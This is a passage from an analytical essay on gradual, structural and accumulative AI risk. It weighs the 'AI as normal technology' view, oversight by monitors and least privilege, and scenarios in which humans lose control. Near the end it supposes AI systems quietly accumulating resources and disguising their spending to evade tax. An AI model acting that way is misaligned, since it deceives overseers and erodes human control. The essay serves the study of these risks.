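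Her paper also mentions a weaker version, in which the accumulated harms are catastrophic but not existential, and the evidence supports that version better. Later writers use the term both ways. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) includes mass unemployment and the permanent entrenchment of particular values among accumulative risks, while *What Social Media Teaches Us About Accumulative AI Risks* (2026) treats harms from everyday AI use as separate from existential ones.

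### What would count as evidence

Structural and accumulative risk can occur together, but they require different evidence. To show a structural risk, a researcher would look for people who change their behaviour because AI has changed what they stand to lose. It would be strong evidence if a country put its missiles on higher alert after a rival used AI to improve its submarine tracking, and did so under both cautious and aggressive leaders. If a change of leaders were regularly enough to remove the danger, the explanation would be wrong.

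The important evidence for accumulative risk would be a loss of resilience. Societies that rely more on AI would take longer to recover from shocks of similar size, and harm in one area would make harm in another more likely. A long list of separate AI incidents would not be enough, because a society might repair the damage from each before the next arrived. *What Social Media Teaches Us About Accumulative AI Risks* notes the further difficulty that harm can build up through repeated use without any single event clearly breaking a rule.

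The remedies differ too. A country can't by itself remove the pressure to strike first, because that pressure comes partly from its rival. But it can protect its own power grid, keep paper records in hospitals and support workers who lose their jobs, and each of these would make an accumulative collapse less likely even if no other country did the same. Competition can still hinder these measures, as when companies in Kasirzadeh's scenario resist the taxes for a basic income. Changed incentives may therefore explain why a society fails to repair damage it can see.

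Kilian proposes tracking structural change with an index that combines measures of how fast AI spreads, how far businesses and armies adopt it, how well governments regulate it and how much people depend on it. Researchers could use the results to set up simulations of competing companies and states. He acknowledges that the index would rely on indirect measures and expert judgement, and would not measure any particular risk. For example, a country whose hospitals used AI widely and safely might score as more dependent than one that used it badly in a few places. *The Ecology of AI Risk* (Geist, Meyer and colleagues, 2026) instead derives three risk indicators from models of populations and ecosystems. These would be harder to test than indicators in ecology, because ecologists can compare many lakes, including some that have collapsed, while there is only one world economy.

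Finance may offer a more practical model. *AI, Digital Platforms, and the New Systemic Risk* (Hacker, Edwards and Kasirzadeh, 2026) draws on it because concern about systemic risk has already shaped financial regulation. Since the 2008 crisis, regulators have regularly tested whether large banks could survive a hypothetical recession. Governments could test hospitals similarly by switching off their AI systems for a day and measuring how long staff took to restore normal care. If recovery took steadily longer in hospitals that had used AI for longer, that would be early evidence of the lost resilience Kasirzadeh describes.

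## AI as normal technology: agreement and disagreement with structural-risk theorists

In *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, April 2025), the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor recommend resilience as the main defence against the dangers of AI. A hospital, for example, becomes more resilient by practising working without its AI systems. Like Kasirzadeh, they expect much of the harm to build up gradually. But they don't expect it to end in an existential catastrophe, because they think institutions will have decades to adapt and people will remain in charge of AI.

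"AI as Normal Technology" argues that AI is a tool, and that people can keep it under control without drastic new policies or scientific breakthroughs. "Normal" doesn't mean minor, since the paper also counts electricity and the internet as normal technologies. It presents this view as a description of AI today, a prediction and a piece of advice. It also rejects technological determinism, especially the idea that AI is an agent that determines its own future.

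### Why adoption takes longer than invention

Narayanan and Kapoor distinguish between inventing AI methods, turning them into products, and the slow process of people and organisations learning to use those products. A laboratory can release a better model overnight, but a hospital that wants to use it has to test it, retrain staff and decide who is responsible for its mistakes.

"AI as Normal Technology" uses electricity as its main historical example. Factory owners at first swapped their steam engines for electric power, left everything else where it was, and gained little. The large gains came only after they rearranged their factories around production lines and changed how they hired and trained workers. That took nearly 40 years from the opening of Edison's first central power station.

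Adoption is even slower where mistakes are dangerous. The software company Epic sold hospitals a tool for predicting sepsis that had done well in the company's own tests but missed two-thirds of cases in use. One of the tool's inputs was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics for sepsis, so its test results depended partly on doctors who had already spotted the illness. Narayanan and Kapoor also collected about 50 uses of software that makes decisions about people by predicting what they will do, such as whether a defendant will reoffend. Most still used statistical methods that were decades old.

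None of this requires AI progress to stall. *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (Narayanan and Kapoor, 2025) describes a long causal chain between a more capable model and its effects on society, which gives people "many points of leverage". The AI Futures Project's 2025 reply, *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, disputes that advanced AI will spread slowly. People who fear a slow catastrophe can accept Narayanan and Kapoor's view that it will, because their own arguments already assume it.

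### Control by many partial means

Narayanan and Kapoor separate capability from power, the ability to change one's surroundings. They expect AI to keep getting more capable and want to limit how much power people give it. Discussions of superintelligence, by contrast, often treat control as something people either have or lose. Researchers who worry about superintelligence usually doubt that anyone can keep power from a sufficiently capable AI, so they try to make its aims safe instead.

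Many ordinary techniques can limit an AI system's power. Auditors can test the system before release, monitors can alert people when it behaves oddly, and automatic cut-outs can stop it when losses pass a set level. The computer security rule of "least privilege" gives a system only the access its task requires. An AI that books business trips needs a calendar and a spending limit, but not the password to the company's bank account.

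Narayanan and Kapoor have little faith in the most obvious safeguard, which is to have a person approve every action. They say this person usually becomes "a rubber stamp", or else the system loses out to a less safe one that works faster. Critch expected competition to erode oversight in this way, as it does for the company directors in his scenario. Narayanan and Kapoor instead expect firms to invent cheaper forms of oversight, because badly controlled AI makes expensive mistakes. They predict that a growing share of human work will consist of controlling AI, much as many factory workers now monitor machines instead of doing the job by hand.

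### How much of the structural worry they accept

Narayanan and Kapoor list inequality, mass surveillance, the decline of the free press, concentrated power and democratic backsliding among the risks of normal AI. They argue that if they are right about the technology, these risks matter far more than the catastrophes that dominate the debate. They write that the shift of attention they recommend "roughly maps onto" Kasirzadeh's distinction between decisive and accumulative risk. But they say that her account relies largely on attackers, while their concern is "simply about the current path of capitalism", and they think the harms are unlikely to be existential.

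"AI as Normal Technology" leaves out the attackers, which brings it closer to the gradual disempowerment argument than Kasirzadeh is. The whole disagreement about catastrophe then depends on the paper's second point, for which it offers less support. The closest it comes to evidence is the Industrial Revolution, which badly disrupted society through crowded cities, harsh working conditions and exploitation, but also led to socialism and Marxism in response.

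Kulveit and his co-authors would object to the comparison on the grounds that British factory workers could strike because their employers needed them at the machines, and that this need helped them win shorter hours. But it doesn't explain every reform. In 1833 Parliament banned children under nine from most textile mills, though those children had no votes and very little bargaining power. Some people acted for them out of conscience, which is a reason to hope that a society might protect people it doesn't need.

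Narayanan and Kapoor worry less about competition than Critch or Hendrycks do. They point out that American steamboat companies, meatpackers and mines cut corners on safety to keep up with rivals until regulation made them bear the cost. Among self-driving car companies, Cruise was more aggressive than Waymo, had a worse safety record and lost its licence. But Narayanan and Kapoor admit that regulation has worked less well for social media, because it is hard to prove that a particular feed caused harm and regulators were slow. The losses described in arguments that assume slow AI progress look much more like those from social media than like a car crash. Narayanan and Kapoor also leave military AI out of their analysis, although rivalry between armed states is one of the main pressures in the gradual disempowerment argument.

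Both sides distrust remedies that concentrate power. Narayanan and Kapoor oppose what they call nonproliferation, meaning limits on who may have powerful AI, because it would leave a few companies and governments in control and create single points of failure. They defended this position in May 2026 against the journalist Derek Thompson. By their summary of *The Big Question Lurking Beneath the AI Debate* (Thompson, 2026), he accepts their account of jobs but thinks the risks of AI-assisted attacks justify extraordinary government action. In their reply, *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* (Kapoor and Narayanan, 2026), they concede that slow adoption doesn't protect against such attacks, since an attacker doesn't have to wait for an organisation to change its habits. They would still rather strengthen hospitals, power grids and the screening of orders for synthetic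 DNA than let the executive decide which models anyone may publish. Duvenaud similarly fears that governments will keep the best AI for themselves.

Narayanan and Kapoor have also found common ground with people who expect much faster AI progress. *AI 2027* is a scenario in which AI takes over AI research and soon becomes superintelligent. In November 2025, three of its authors joined Narayanan and Kapoor in writing *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology* for Asterisk. They all agreed that AI would remain a normal technology until "strong AGI", meaning systems that can do virtually everything the best humans can, only faster and more cheaply. Narayanan and Kapoor agreed that their view would have failed if such systems were in use within ten years. The group called alignment unsolved and said that current AI should not have autonomous control of nuclear weapons, technology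 companies or government decision-making. They also said that the spread of AI through the economy is generally good.

Anyone who accepts the gradual disempowerment argument would have trouble accepting those last two points together. A government can refuse to let AI make its decisions and still let it summarise the evidence, rank the options and draft the letters. None of these steps hands over the decision, but after enough of them the minister may be choosing between two options that the system wrote.

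### Time to adapt, or time to lose influence

The joint statement predicts that AI will spread in the near future through industries "slowly handing over tasks to AIs" once they are convinced that the systems are reliable enough. It presents this gradual handover as reassuring, whereas Kulveit and his co-authors would consider it the start of the problem.

The bank in the earlier example could spend twenty years introducing its lending system. It would test the system on small loans first, regulators would inspect it, and courts would settle who pays for its errors. If the bank replaced a tenth of its remaining loan officers each year, about 12% of them would be left at the end. If it replaced only 3% a year, 54% would be left after twenty years and 22% after fifty. Every safeguard could work perfectly in both cases, because the safeguards look for errors, and a system that makes fewer errors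 than people will pass. Most of the safeguards that Narayanan and Kapoor describe slow the adoption of unreliable AI, so they weaken as AI becomes reliable.

Cars spread slowly enough to give regulators plenty of time. Narayanan and Kapoor note that in the early decades, people didn't consider safety the manufacturer's job. Since the 1920s, American road deaths per mile have fallen by more than 90%. Over the same period, American towns spread out until many people couldn't get to work or buy food without a car, and safer cars didn't change that. Dutch cities were heading the same way until the 1970s, when protests over road deaths helped persuade governments to rebuild streets for bicycles. Both countries had time to limit their dependence on cars, but only the Dutch used much of it to do so.

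Narayanan and Kapoor's answer, in *Why AI hasn't replaced software engineers, and won't* (Narayanan and Kapoor, 2026), is that even if the technical barriers disappear, people can choose together to keep humans accountable through norms, law and policy. In *What will be left for us to work on?*, a talk to machine-learning researchers in Seoul, Narayanan (2026) said that a future in which AI owns and runs companies is "already dystopian", whether or not the AI is aligned. This is close to Kulveit's position. Narayanan added that preventing such a future would take policy, politics and hard work, and that success wasn't guaranteed.

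At this point Kapoor and Narayanan stop predicting and start recommending. Competition would put whoever follows their recommendation first at a disadvantage, unless a government imposes it on a whole industry at once. Yet by their own account, decades of added veto points and procedures have hobbled the American government, and even measures with support from both camps, such as transparency rules and audits, had produced no concrete federal action by May 2026. If institutions need decades to adapt, their failure to start on these easier measures is a bad sign.

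In November 2026 they and a colleague founded a research organisation to work on this. Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, call institutions a source of stability that also needs "serious reforms". They criticise both people who expect superintelligence to overcome every obstacle and people who want to protect existing institutions from any disruption. The gradual disempowerment argument raises a third possibility, that institutions will reform energetically and become very good at running without people.

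In *Refusing "Normal Technology"* (Watters, 2026), the education writer Audrey Watters agrees that people who predict doom ignore society's ability to respond, but thinks that calling AI normal also assumes that technology advances in a fixed direction and everyone adjusts. She draws on the historian David Noble, who argued that corporate and military interests shaped industrial automation in post-war America. Her complaint is partly unfair, since Narayanan and Kapoor want institutions to shape AI as well as adapt to it. But she is right that they say much more about adapting to AI than about refusing it. A school that keeps its teachers and decides not to use AI tutors is also exercising control.

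Part of the disagreement may only be about dates. Narayanan and Kapoor do not try to describe what comes after the world they foresee, because they think that would be like trying to predict computers at the start of the Industrial Revolution. They think people will be better able to prepare when that later world is closer. The gradual disempowerment argument is largely about that later world, in which hardly anyone works. It also gives a reason not to wait, because people may have less power to change course by the time they can see what is coming.

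### Whether supervising AI keeps people in control

Narayanan compares the worker of the future to a crane operator, who decides where the load goes while the machine lifts it. He and Kapoor find the same division in software, where engineers decide what to build, write the code, check it, and take responsibility for it. AI has taken over much of the coding, but engineers still do the deciding and checking, and they are finding that supervising AI is hard work. The prominent programmer Simon Willison has said it leaves him mentally exhausted by 11 in the morning.

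If most work becomes the supervision of AI, as "AI as Normal Technology" predicts, institutions will go on needing people, and the gradual disempowerment argument loses its most important premise. A great deal therefore depends on what a supervisor can do. Suppose a bank employs someone to approve 300 of the system's loans in a day of seven and a half hours. The 90 seconds available for each loan is enough to notice a missing signature but not to judge whether a family can afford the debt. The bank could instead have the system pass on only the five cases where its confidence is lowest. The supervisor would then have time to think, but would not see a policy that the system applies with high confidence to everyone else.

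It also matters whether a supervisor can refuse. Twenty people who can each stop all lending might have more influence than several hundred loan officers had, provided the bank can't easily replace them. American air traffic controllers were in a similar position when they went on strike in August 1981, because their work was essential. But President Reagan was able to dismiss more than 11,000 of them, and supervisors, military controllers and colleagues who had stayed at work soon had most flights running again.

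Critics have asked how much people would still decide. In the discussion of *Is AI as normal technology a misnomer*, one commenter suggested that chief executives could hand many of their decisions to narrow AI systems. Narayanan and Kapoor's rule of least privilege would not prevent this, because a chief executive could have very little left to decide even if each system had only the access it needed.

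Narayanan warned his audience in Seoul against treating AI agents as black boxes that do a job unobserved, because this leads people to "gradually give up control over time". He also described a "dependence spiral", in which someone uses AI for a task they haven't mastered and loses what little skill they had. His remedy is to learn the task first, which a determined professor can do. But if a bank no longer employs junior loan officers, it will eventually have supervisors who have never made a loan.

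An extreme but hopeful case from mathematics shows that AI can produce work too long for people to follow and, if asked, shorten it enough for them to read. In November 2026, Claude and the mathematician Levent Alpoge proved the Riemann hypothesis, a famous conjecture about prime numbers from 1859. According to Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI #196*, the proof ran to 17.4 million lines of Lean, a language that lets a computer check each step. Someone reading 1,000 lines an hour would need almost nine working years to read it. Anthropic then used Claude to cut the proof to 76,000 lines, which would take about two weeks to read.

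### Which forecasts have held up

The Riemann proof also made a forecast out of date. In the joint statement of November 2025, all five authors expected that AI would still be unable to discover new science independently in early 2029. Claude worked with a mathematician on the proof, but by late 2026 AI was producing important new proofs so often that the forecast no longer holds. In July 2026 Narayanan said that language models were "nowhere close" to the great "Eureka moments" of human science, a remark that was out of date about four months later.

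Recursive self-improvement, in which AI builds better AI, has also become central to their work. In September 2025 they wrote that researchers were nowhere near it, and added in a footnote that their thesis was more likely to be wrong if anyone achieved it. By July 2026 Narayanan was calling it achievable in the laboratory, and measuring progress towards it is now one of four research aims at their new organisation. They still see a gap between tasks with checkable answers and open-ended research. In their first tests, expert reviewers rejected the papers AI agents wrote.

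Two of the 2025 forecasts are harder to judge. "AI as Normal Technology" predicts that AI will not do much better than trained people at forecasting events such as elections, or at persuading people to act against their own interests. The paper allows the human forecasters to work in teams with simple software, and admits that making the predictions precise requires care.

Their claims about adoption have held up better. Their 2026 essay on software engineers cites research in which AI increased the amount of code developers wrote eightfold but the number of software releases by only 30%. Narayanan's team also found that AI agents became much more accurate over about two years, while their reliability rose by only five or ten percentage points. An agent that completes 70% of tasks is much more useful if it always succeeds at the same ones than if any task might fail. These results fit slow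 adoption, though less than two years of evidence can't confirm a forecast about decades.

*AI is not normal technology*, a 2026 reply, suggests that the original essay remains popular mainly because people would like it to be true, and its author admits to sharing the wish. That doesn't count against the theory. A more serious worry is that the theory is hard to test. Narayanan and Kapoor say a new breakthrough shouldn't make anyone doubt them, since they predict slow effects however fast capabilities rise. This is consistent, but it means that only evidence about adoption could prove them wrong. They identify the most useful evidence of this kind, a rise in poorly supervised use of AI for high-stakes tasks, and call the lack of data on it one of the most critical gaps.

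Filling that gap would be a better test of their theory than of the catastrophe arguments that assume slow progress. By this measure, the bank with twenty conscientious supervisors would count as a success, even though it had almost stopped needing people. Researchers would also have to find out how often the supervisors overrule the system, and whether those who overrule it keep their jobs.

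## The case that the slow arguments are still determinist

Jedlička, of the Czech Academy of Sciences, argued in August 2026 that the slow arguments remain largely determinist because they leave out negative feedback, meaning reactions that slow or reverse the change that caused them. For example, if the supervisors of a bank's lending system often overruled it and kept their jobs, the bank would rely on the system less.

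He concentrates on Kasirzadeh's account of accumulating harms and on gradual disempowerment. He credits both with bringing economies, cultures and states into the discussion, but says that technology still drives events in both accounts. In his reading, each decline makes the others worse, and society slides towards catastrophe without serious opposition.

Even mild resistance can change the outcome, provided it keeps working. Suppose that complaints about job losses at the bank replacing 3% of its remaining loan officers a year cut that rate by a tenth each year, to 2.7% in the second year, 2.4% in the third and so on. After twenty years the bank has 77% of its loan officers left, compared with 54% without the complaints, and the figure never falls below about 74%.

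Jedlička blames the omission partly on the theory behind both accounts, which treats society as a set of connected systems. Sociologists criticised that approach in the 1950s because it left little room for conflict between people who want different things. Jedlička also objects to assuming that present trends will continue. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) write in *Gradual Disempowerment* that the danger could emerge from "the natural evolution of current trends and incentives". But people who tolerate AI while it has taken few jobs may not tolerate it once it has taken a third of all jobs.

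### How a gradual trend could change direction

Jedlička starts with how people interpret a technology, because they respond to what they believe about it. He uses an example from the sociologist Robert Merton, in which a sound bank can fail if enough customers believe it is about to fail and withdraw their money. Similarly, if a company makes a bad investment and dismisses 500 people, whether AI caused the dismissals may matter less politically than whether the public thinks it did.

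Beliefs have more influence when people organise around them. Marx predicted a conflict between workers and capitalists, and workers' movements built a programme on the prediction while their opponents organised against it. Jedlička can imagine AI producing two hostile blocs. "AI-loyalists" would depend on the industry for their wages or profits, while their opponents would associate AI mainly with losing their work or independence. Many of the people at risk this time are skilled professionals, who may be better placed to organise than earlier workers. In 2023 American screenwriters went on strike for 148 days, partly over AI, and won a contract that forbids studios from requiring them to use it.

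His third mechanism is path dependence, in which early decisions limit later ones. In 1846 the British Parliament made the narrower of two railway gauges the standard because far more track already used it, even though trains on the wider gauge had run faster in trials. Jedlička expects present choices about training data, safety rules and whether to publish models to have similar lasting effects on later AI. The example is weaker than he needs, because Parliament settled the distance between the rails, but Britain would have had railways either way. A critic of the slow arguments has to find early choices that affect how much influence people keep.

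Differences between political systems could do that. The European Union has a long history of protecting workers and might cushion the loss of jobs. China's Communist Party can control how companies deploy AI, while the United States leaves much more to the companies. Kulveit and his co-authors describe a disempowerment that would be "global and permanent", but Jedlička thinks countries are more likely to diverge.

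The last mechanism is psychological. According to reactance theory, people who feel they are losing a freedom become motivated to get it back. Someone whose AI assistant plans every meal and appointment may turn it off for that reason. Attachment has the opposite effect. Jedlička cites a 2026 study in which children bonded within days with robots that couldn't speak, and turned to them for comfort while separated from their mothers. He expects some people to defend AI companions and others to resent them, and thinks the division could spread into politics.

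Only some of this would slow AI down. The loyalists might win, and attachment would probably speed up adoption. Jedlička accepts that some paths end in disempowerment, and that a government could even suppress a revolt and strengthen the existing order. His main claim is that there are more possible futures than the slow arguments allow. That is a good reason to doubt any one detailed scenario, but a country could still end up disempowered after ten years of strikes and riots. To show that disempowerment is unlikely, he would have to show that most paths avoid it, and he acknowledges that he has no systematic way to say when each mechanism would be decisive.

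### Changing society before the breakthrough

A technological singularity is a threshold in AI development, such as an intelligence explosion, beyond which progress becomes extremely fast. Writers usually assume that society changes when AI crosses the threshold or afterwards. Jedlička thinks society could change first, because people can act on what they expect. He uses the term "social singularity" for the point at which reactions to expected AI become strong enough to redirect its development or use. The term covers more than protests or slow regulators.

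A prediction can defeat itself, just as a forecast of heavy traffic can send drivers down another road. If *Gradual Disempowerment* persuaded enough governments to protect human influence, its prediction would fail because people had believed it. That failure would not be evidence that the original reasoning was wrong.

The idea also raises a problem of timing that Jedlička doesn't spell out. In the gradual disempowerment argument, people lose their leverage as institutions stop needing their work. The unemployed have the strongest grievance but no employer to strike against. But people who expect AI to replace them can act while their employers still need them, as the screenwriters did. If most people reacted early enough, they could use the leverage that, under this argument, they will later lose.

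Expecting a technology can also bring it closer. Technology and Society's *Is the AI “Revolution” the Latest Example of Technological Change Driving History?* (2026) discusses the letter that Albert Einstein signed in August 1939, written mostly by the physicist Leo Szilard. It warned President Roosevelt that a nuclear chain reaction might make extremely powerful bombs possible, and it ended with a hint that Germany was interested in uranium. The letter helped to start the American effort that became the Manhattan Project. Germany never made a sustained attempt to build the bomb. The United States reorganised a large part of its science out of fear of a weapon that didn't exist, and so built that weapon sooner. Jedlička says anticipation could accelerate AI as well as restrain it. Whether it restrains AI probably depends on whether people fear the technology itself or fear that a rival will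 get it first.

### Competition as the missing cause

Dafoe had offered an explanation for that second fear in a 2015 article on technological determinism. Scholars mostly use "determinist" as an accusation, and he wanted to defend what was right in determinism. He noticed that researchers who study particular inventors and decisions tend to find people making choices, while those who study centuries tend to find patterns that nobody chose. He thinks both groups can be right about the scale they study.

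In a 2025 interview with 80,000 Hours, he compared the dispute to an imaginary science of waves. One group of researchers finds that wind makes ripples, another that throwing rocks does, and a third that the water is highest when the Moon is overhead. The first two groups would be wrong to dismiss the third just because nobody could yet explain how the Moon moved the sea, but the third group would still have to explain it.

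Dafoe himself attributes the large patterns to economic and military competition. A society can ignore a new technology as long as its neighbours do. Once a neighbour uses it to become richer or better armed, the society has to copy the neighbour or risk losing its resources. This happens even when wars are rare, because governments imagine losing one and prepare. Dafoe's reply to the comparison of technology with an open door is that competition "forces us through".

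Dafoe's best case is Japan. The Tokugawa shoguns restricted gun-making and kept most foreigners out for more than two centuries. Dafoe goes too far when he says that the Japanese forgot how to make guns, since farmers kept using matchlocks to drive boar and deer off their crops. But Japanese weapons fell far behind, and in 1853 an American squadron under Commodore Matthew Perry, with two steamships, arrived to demand trade. Perry promised to return with more ships. Within fifteen years the old government had fallen, and its successors set out to learn all they could about Western industry. Japan had been free to choose only until a stronger power interfered. Rob Wiblin, the interviewer, pointed out that the sea had protected Japan for a long time, and that a country on the plains of Asia would have had much less freedom.

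Britain is a milder example. It kept small local power companies, which the historian Thomas Hughes thought suited its tradition of local democracy, until the cost became too high. Dafoe puts the turning point at the Second World War, but the First World War had already exposed the weakness of local supply, and Parliament approved a national grid in 1926. No enemy forced Britain to build the grid, and the country remained a democracy. Competition limited Britain's choice of electricity system but settled little else.

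*Technological Change and the International System* supports Dafoe's mechanism with broader evidence, drawn from two centuries of technology adoption. It finds that countries adopt new technology faster when power is less concentrated, because leaders then have more reason to fear attack or coercion, and that governments promote adoption more when they worry about rising competition. The speed of adoption therefore depends partly on politics. The findings are less informative about how societies turn out. Britain, Germany and the Soviet Union, for example, all mechanised their armies in the 1930s under very different governments.

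### Does competition answer the charge?

Kulveit and colleagues support their argument by citing Dafoe's article and *Anarchy as Architect* (2024), in which MacInnes and colleagues argue that pressure from rival states strongly affects how far a state supports its people's well-being. MacInnes and colleagues say an invention that seems useful can make life worse if it helps unequal kinds of state win. They conclude that under competition, "what is effective becomes mandatory whether or not it is good for people". Dafoe co-wrote *Anarchy as Architect*, so the two works aren't independent support.

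Citing this research answers part of Jedlička's charge. If states automate because they fear other states, technology is developing for a social reason rather than by its own logic. Treaties or a safer balance of power could weaken that fear. Dafoe himself says military competition has declined a great deal in modern times.

The citation is also a concession that if competition stays fierce, a change in technology can change which kind of state survives, whatever its citizens would prefer. *Anarchy as Architect* then comes close to determinism, with competition as an added condition. Jedlička can fairly ask why that condition should hold everywhere and for long enough. Japan's isolation lasted two centuries, and a delay that long would matter to anyone forecasting the effects of AI.

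The three claims that "determinism" combines give a more precise verdict. The table applies them to the main slow arguments.

| Argument | Autonomy: does technology follow its own logic? | Sufficiency: does capability alone settle the outcome? | Passivity: do people's actions leave the outcome unchanged? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Christiano's failure stories | No. Firms and states want what AI can do. | No. The result also depends on whether researchers solve alignment. | Partly. Investigations and rules work for years, then fail. |
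| Critch's production web | No. Companies automate to keep their customers. | No. Different rules of competition could change the ending. | Yes for one firm or country, no for all of them together. |
| Hendrycks on selection | At first no, but later AI systems design their successors. | No. Laws and customers affect which systems spread. | Yes for one developer, no if the world coordinates. |
| Zwetsloot and Dafoe on submarines | No. States look for a military advantage. | No. Treaties and new tactics also matter. | No. Either side can make a first strike less tempting. |
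| Kasirzadeh's perfect storm | Largely yes, as Jedlička reads her. | No. A healthier society survives the same shock better. | Mostly. Public reactions tend to make the collapse worse. |
| Kulveit and colleagues | No. Institutions follow their own incentives. | Partly. AI must be able to replace people, and competition must make institutions use it. | No at present, but increasingly yes as people lose influence. |

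The weakest accusation is that these arguments treat technology as autonomous. Jedlička says that determinists treat technology as the main source of agency, but in most of these arguments companies and governments make the decisions, for reasons familiar from the history of business and war. His criticism about passivity is stronger. In several of these arguments, one actor alone can do almost nothing, although all the actors together could do a great deal. The argument then depends on how likely they are to act together.

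"People will lose control unless they coordinate" differs in practice from "people will lose control" only if people are able to coordinate. If a village will flood unless the villages upstream repair their dams, people can do something about it, but they can't if it will flood unless the rain stops. Kulveit and colleagues intend their warning to be the kind people can act on. They say that "it is currently possible to intervene", and they recommend regulation, taxes and international agreements. But they also say that limits on AI would be much less effective without wide adoption, and they don't say how wide.

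The number of powers that must join could decide whether an agreement succeeds. Suppose five powers have to limit automation, and each independently has an 80% chance of joining. If the agreement needs all five, its chance of success is about 33%. If any four are enough, the chance is 74%. Duvenaud's high estimate of doom rests mostly on a failure to coordinate, so it is a forecast about politics as much as about AI. A critic could accept everything he says about technology and still reach a much lower estimate.

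Dafoe also answered the objection that calling advanced AI inevitable stops people from imagining alternatives. People who want to change history, he said, need to know realistically where their effort will last and where the system will resist it. Dafoe was then directing frontier safety and governance at Google DeepMind, and AI companies benefit when the public thinks nobody can stop them. But he had developed the theory years before he joined, and his advice is as useful to a protest movement as to a company.

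### The opposition of 2026

The events of late 2026 partly test whether people push back. On 18 November, Hendrycks's Center for AI Safety released a statement calling Anthropic "not a safe AI company". It accused Anthropic of warning against self-improving AI while racing to build it. According to *Nobel and Turing winners sign statement calling Anthropic unsafe before IPO* (The Next Web, 2026), the signers ranged from safety researchers to people who want AI to advance faster. The organisers counted more than 1,000 signatures within a week.

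Anthropic went public the next day as planned and raised about $81 billion. The Associated Press reported that the shares rose 17% on the first day. They soon fell below the offer price, but Fortune reported that by 4 December they were about 45% above it. The statement gave critics of AI companies a broad coalition and put a specific accusation on record, but it didn't stop investors from paying for more development. The organisers also objected that in February Anthropic had dropped its commitments to pause even if its competitors carried on. Companies can have several reasons for such a decision, but Dafoe's theory predicts that such promises will be hard to keep.

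The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced in September, would change what every American company may legally do. It would outlaw superintelligent AI and systems with certain warning signs, pause advanced AI development and create a federal Department of Artificial Intelligence. If Congress doesn't pass it before the session ends in early January, its sponsors will have to introduce it again. The bill has given Congress a detailed ban to debate. *Bernie Sanders' 'Superintelligence' Ban Would Criminalize Today's AI* (Reason, 2026) reports that in November Casar called a narrower ban, on AI that builds better AI, a priority for the next Congress.

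Opponents of AI can share the determinism that Jedlička criticises. In a video released in October 2025, Sanders warned that AI could destroy nearly 100 million American jobs in ten years. Technology and Society accuses him of treating AI there as a force from outside society to which people can only adapt. His remedies at the time included a 32-hour working week with no loss of pay and higher taxes on the rich. The accusation was a little unfair even then, since Sanders also said that the outcome wasn't inevitable. It applies poorly to the bill, because a legislator who proposes to forbid a technology is treating its arrival as a choice.

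On 23 November the UN Secretary-General, António Guterres, called on countries to develop a global framework for managing AI risks, with independent oversight, within a year (*UN chief calls for world to agree on AI oversight within a year*, Al Jazeera, 2026). Of these three efforts, his most directly addresses rivalry between states, which Dafoe thinks drives adoption. It gives people a date by which to judge governments, but it doesn't bind any of them, because a Secretary-General can't make rules for member states. Less than two weeks later, there was no framework to assess.

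All this is evidence against any scenario in which the public hardly reacts. It is much weaker evidence of negative feedback, because that requires the opposition to slow or reverse something, and none of these three efforts had clearly done so by early December 2026. The screenwriters' contract is better evidence, although it covers only one industry. The writers won it by withholding work that the studios needed, a form of pressure that signatures and United Nations appeals lack.

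### Why defenders expect resistance to weaken

Jedlička overstates when he says that feedback in the disempowerment argument only makes the risk worse. Kulveit and colleagues discuss strikes, boycotts, protest, revolution and regulation, and explain why they expect each to become less effective. He notes their view that AI-equipped security forces would hold off a revolution, but treats it as a marginal assumption. It is more central than that, because the argument is largely about people losing their means of resistance.

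Part of their explanation is economic, since people without work or income have little to withhold in a strike or boycott. Rules that keep people in charge also reduce AI's benefits, and the more they reduce them, the more a company gains by evading the rules. Kulveit and his co-authors therefore regard limits on AI mostly as stopgaps.

They also expect AI to help governments predict unrest and stop it before it grows. A model by the sociologist Mark Granovetter, whom Jedlička cites on why upheavals are hard to foresee, shows how powerful that could be. In the model, 100 people are in a square. One will riot alone, another will join once one person is rioting, a third once two are, and so on up to the last, who waits for 99. All 100 end up rioting. But if the second person waits for two rioters instead of one, the first riots alone and nobody follows. The two crowds look almost identical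 beforehand, so we can infer little from a quiet public in 2026 about how people will behave in 2036.

Jedlička can use the model to argue that a sudden revolt is always possible. But the model also implies that a government with good enough surveillance could keep the whole square calm by finding and detaining just one person. That would fail if twenty people were each willing to start alone, and widespread unemployment might well produce crowds like that.

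The defenders' reply is strong for a late stage, when machines do most of the work and much of the policing. Before then, the defenders have shown only that competition works against resistance, not how much people could win while institutions still need them. A government also has to build its surveillance system before the unrest begins, and for now it needs engineers to design it, officials to run it and police to make the arrests, any of whom can refuse.

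## Whether the arguments still need misaligned or influence-seeking AI

A government that replaced its engineers, officials and police with obedient machines would no longer face refusals, but somebody would still give the orders. Tom Davidson, who models how quickly AI could take over human work, thinks this is a weak point in the argument for gradual disempowerment. In *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, he writes that the argument's most convincing versions either rely on misaligned AI or end in power concentration, in which a few people gain control while most lose it. If he is right, the argument describes new ways for two familiar dangers to arise, and obedient AI is unlikely to disempower everyone.

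### Owners, taxes and honest advice

Davidson agrees that people will stop earning wages but points out that some will still own the machines. If AI systems receive no pay, all income goes to human owners. If they are paid, companies can run more copies whenever the pay exceeds the cost of running one, so competition should leave AI systems with little to save. Governments could also tax them. If AI systems earned 60% of all income and human owners earned 40%, a 50% tax on the AI systems' income, paid out to people, would raise the human share to 70%.

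Some readers of his essay were less sure, because competition doesn't stop every company from making a profit. An AI system that earned slightly more than it cost to run could invest the difference and build a lasting lead. It could also disguise its own consumption as a business expense. Davidson accepted that such disguised spending could shift the economy towards AI systems' goals while avoiding tax.

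Davidson's political argument starts from the fact that only dozens of people run the leading AI companies and the most powerful governments. If researchers had solved alignment, these people could ask truthful AI advisers whether their plans would cost them power. They would also deal with each other repeatedly, so anyone who broke an agreement could expect the others to retaliate. Davidson finds it hard to see how Donald Trump, Xi Jinping and the heads of AI companies would all end up powerless. He guesses that the disempowerment of all humans despite solved alignment is a tenth as likely as extreme power concentration or a catastrophe caused by misaligned AI.

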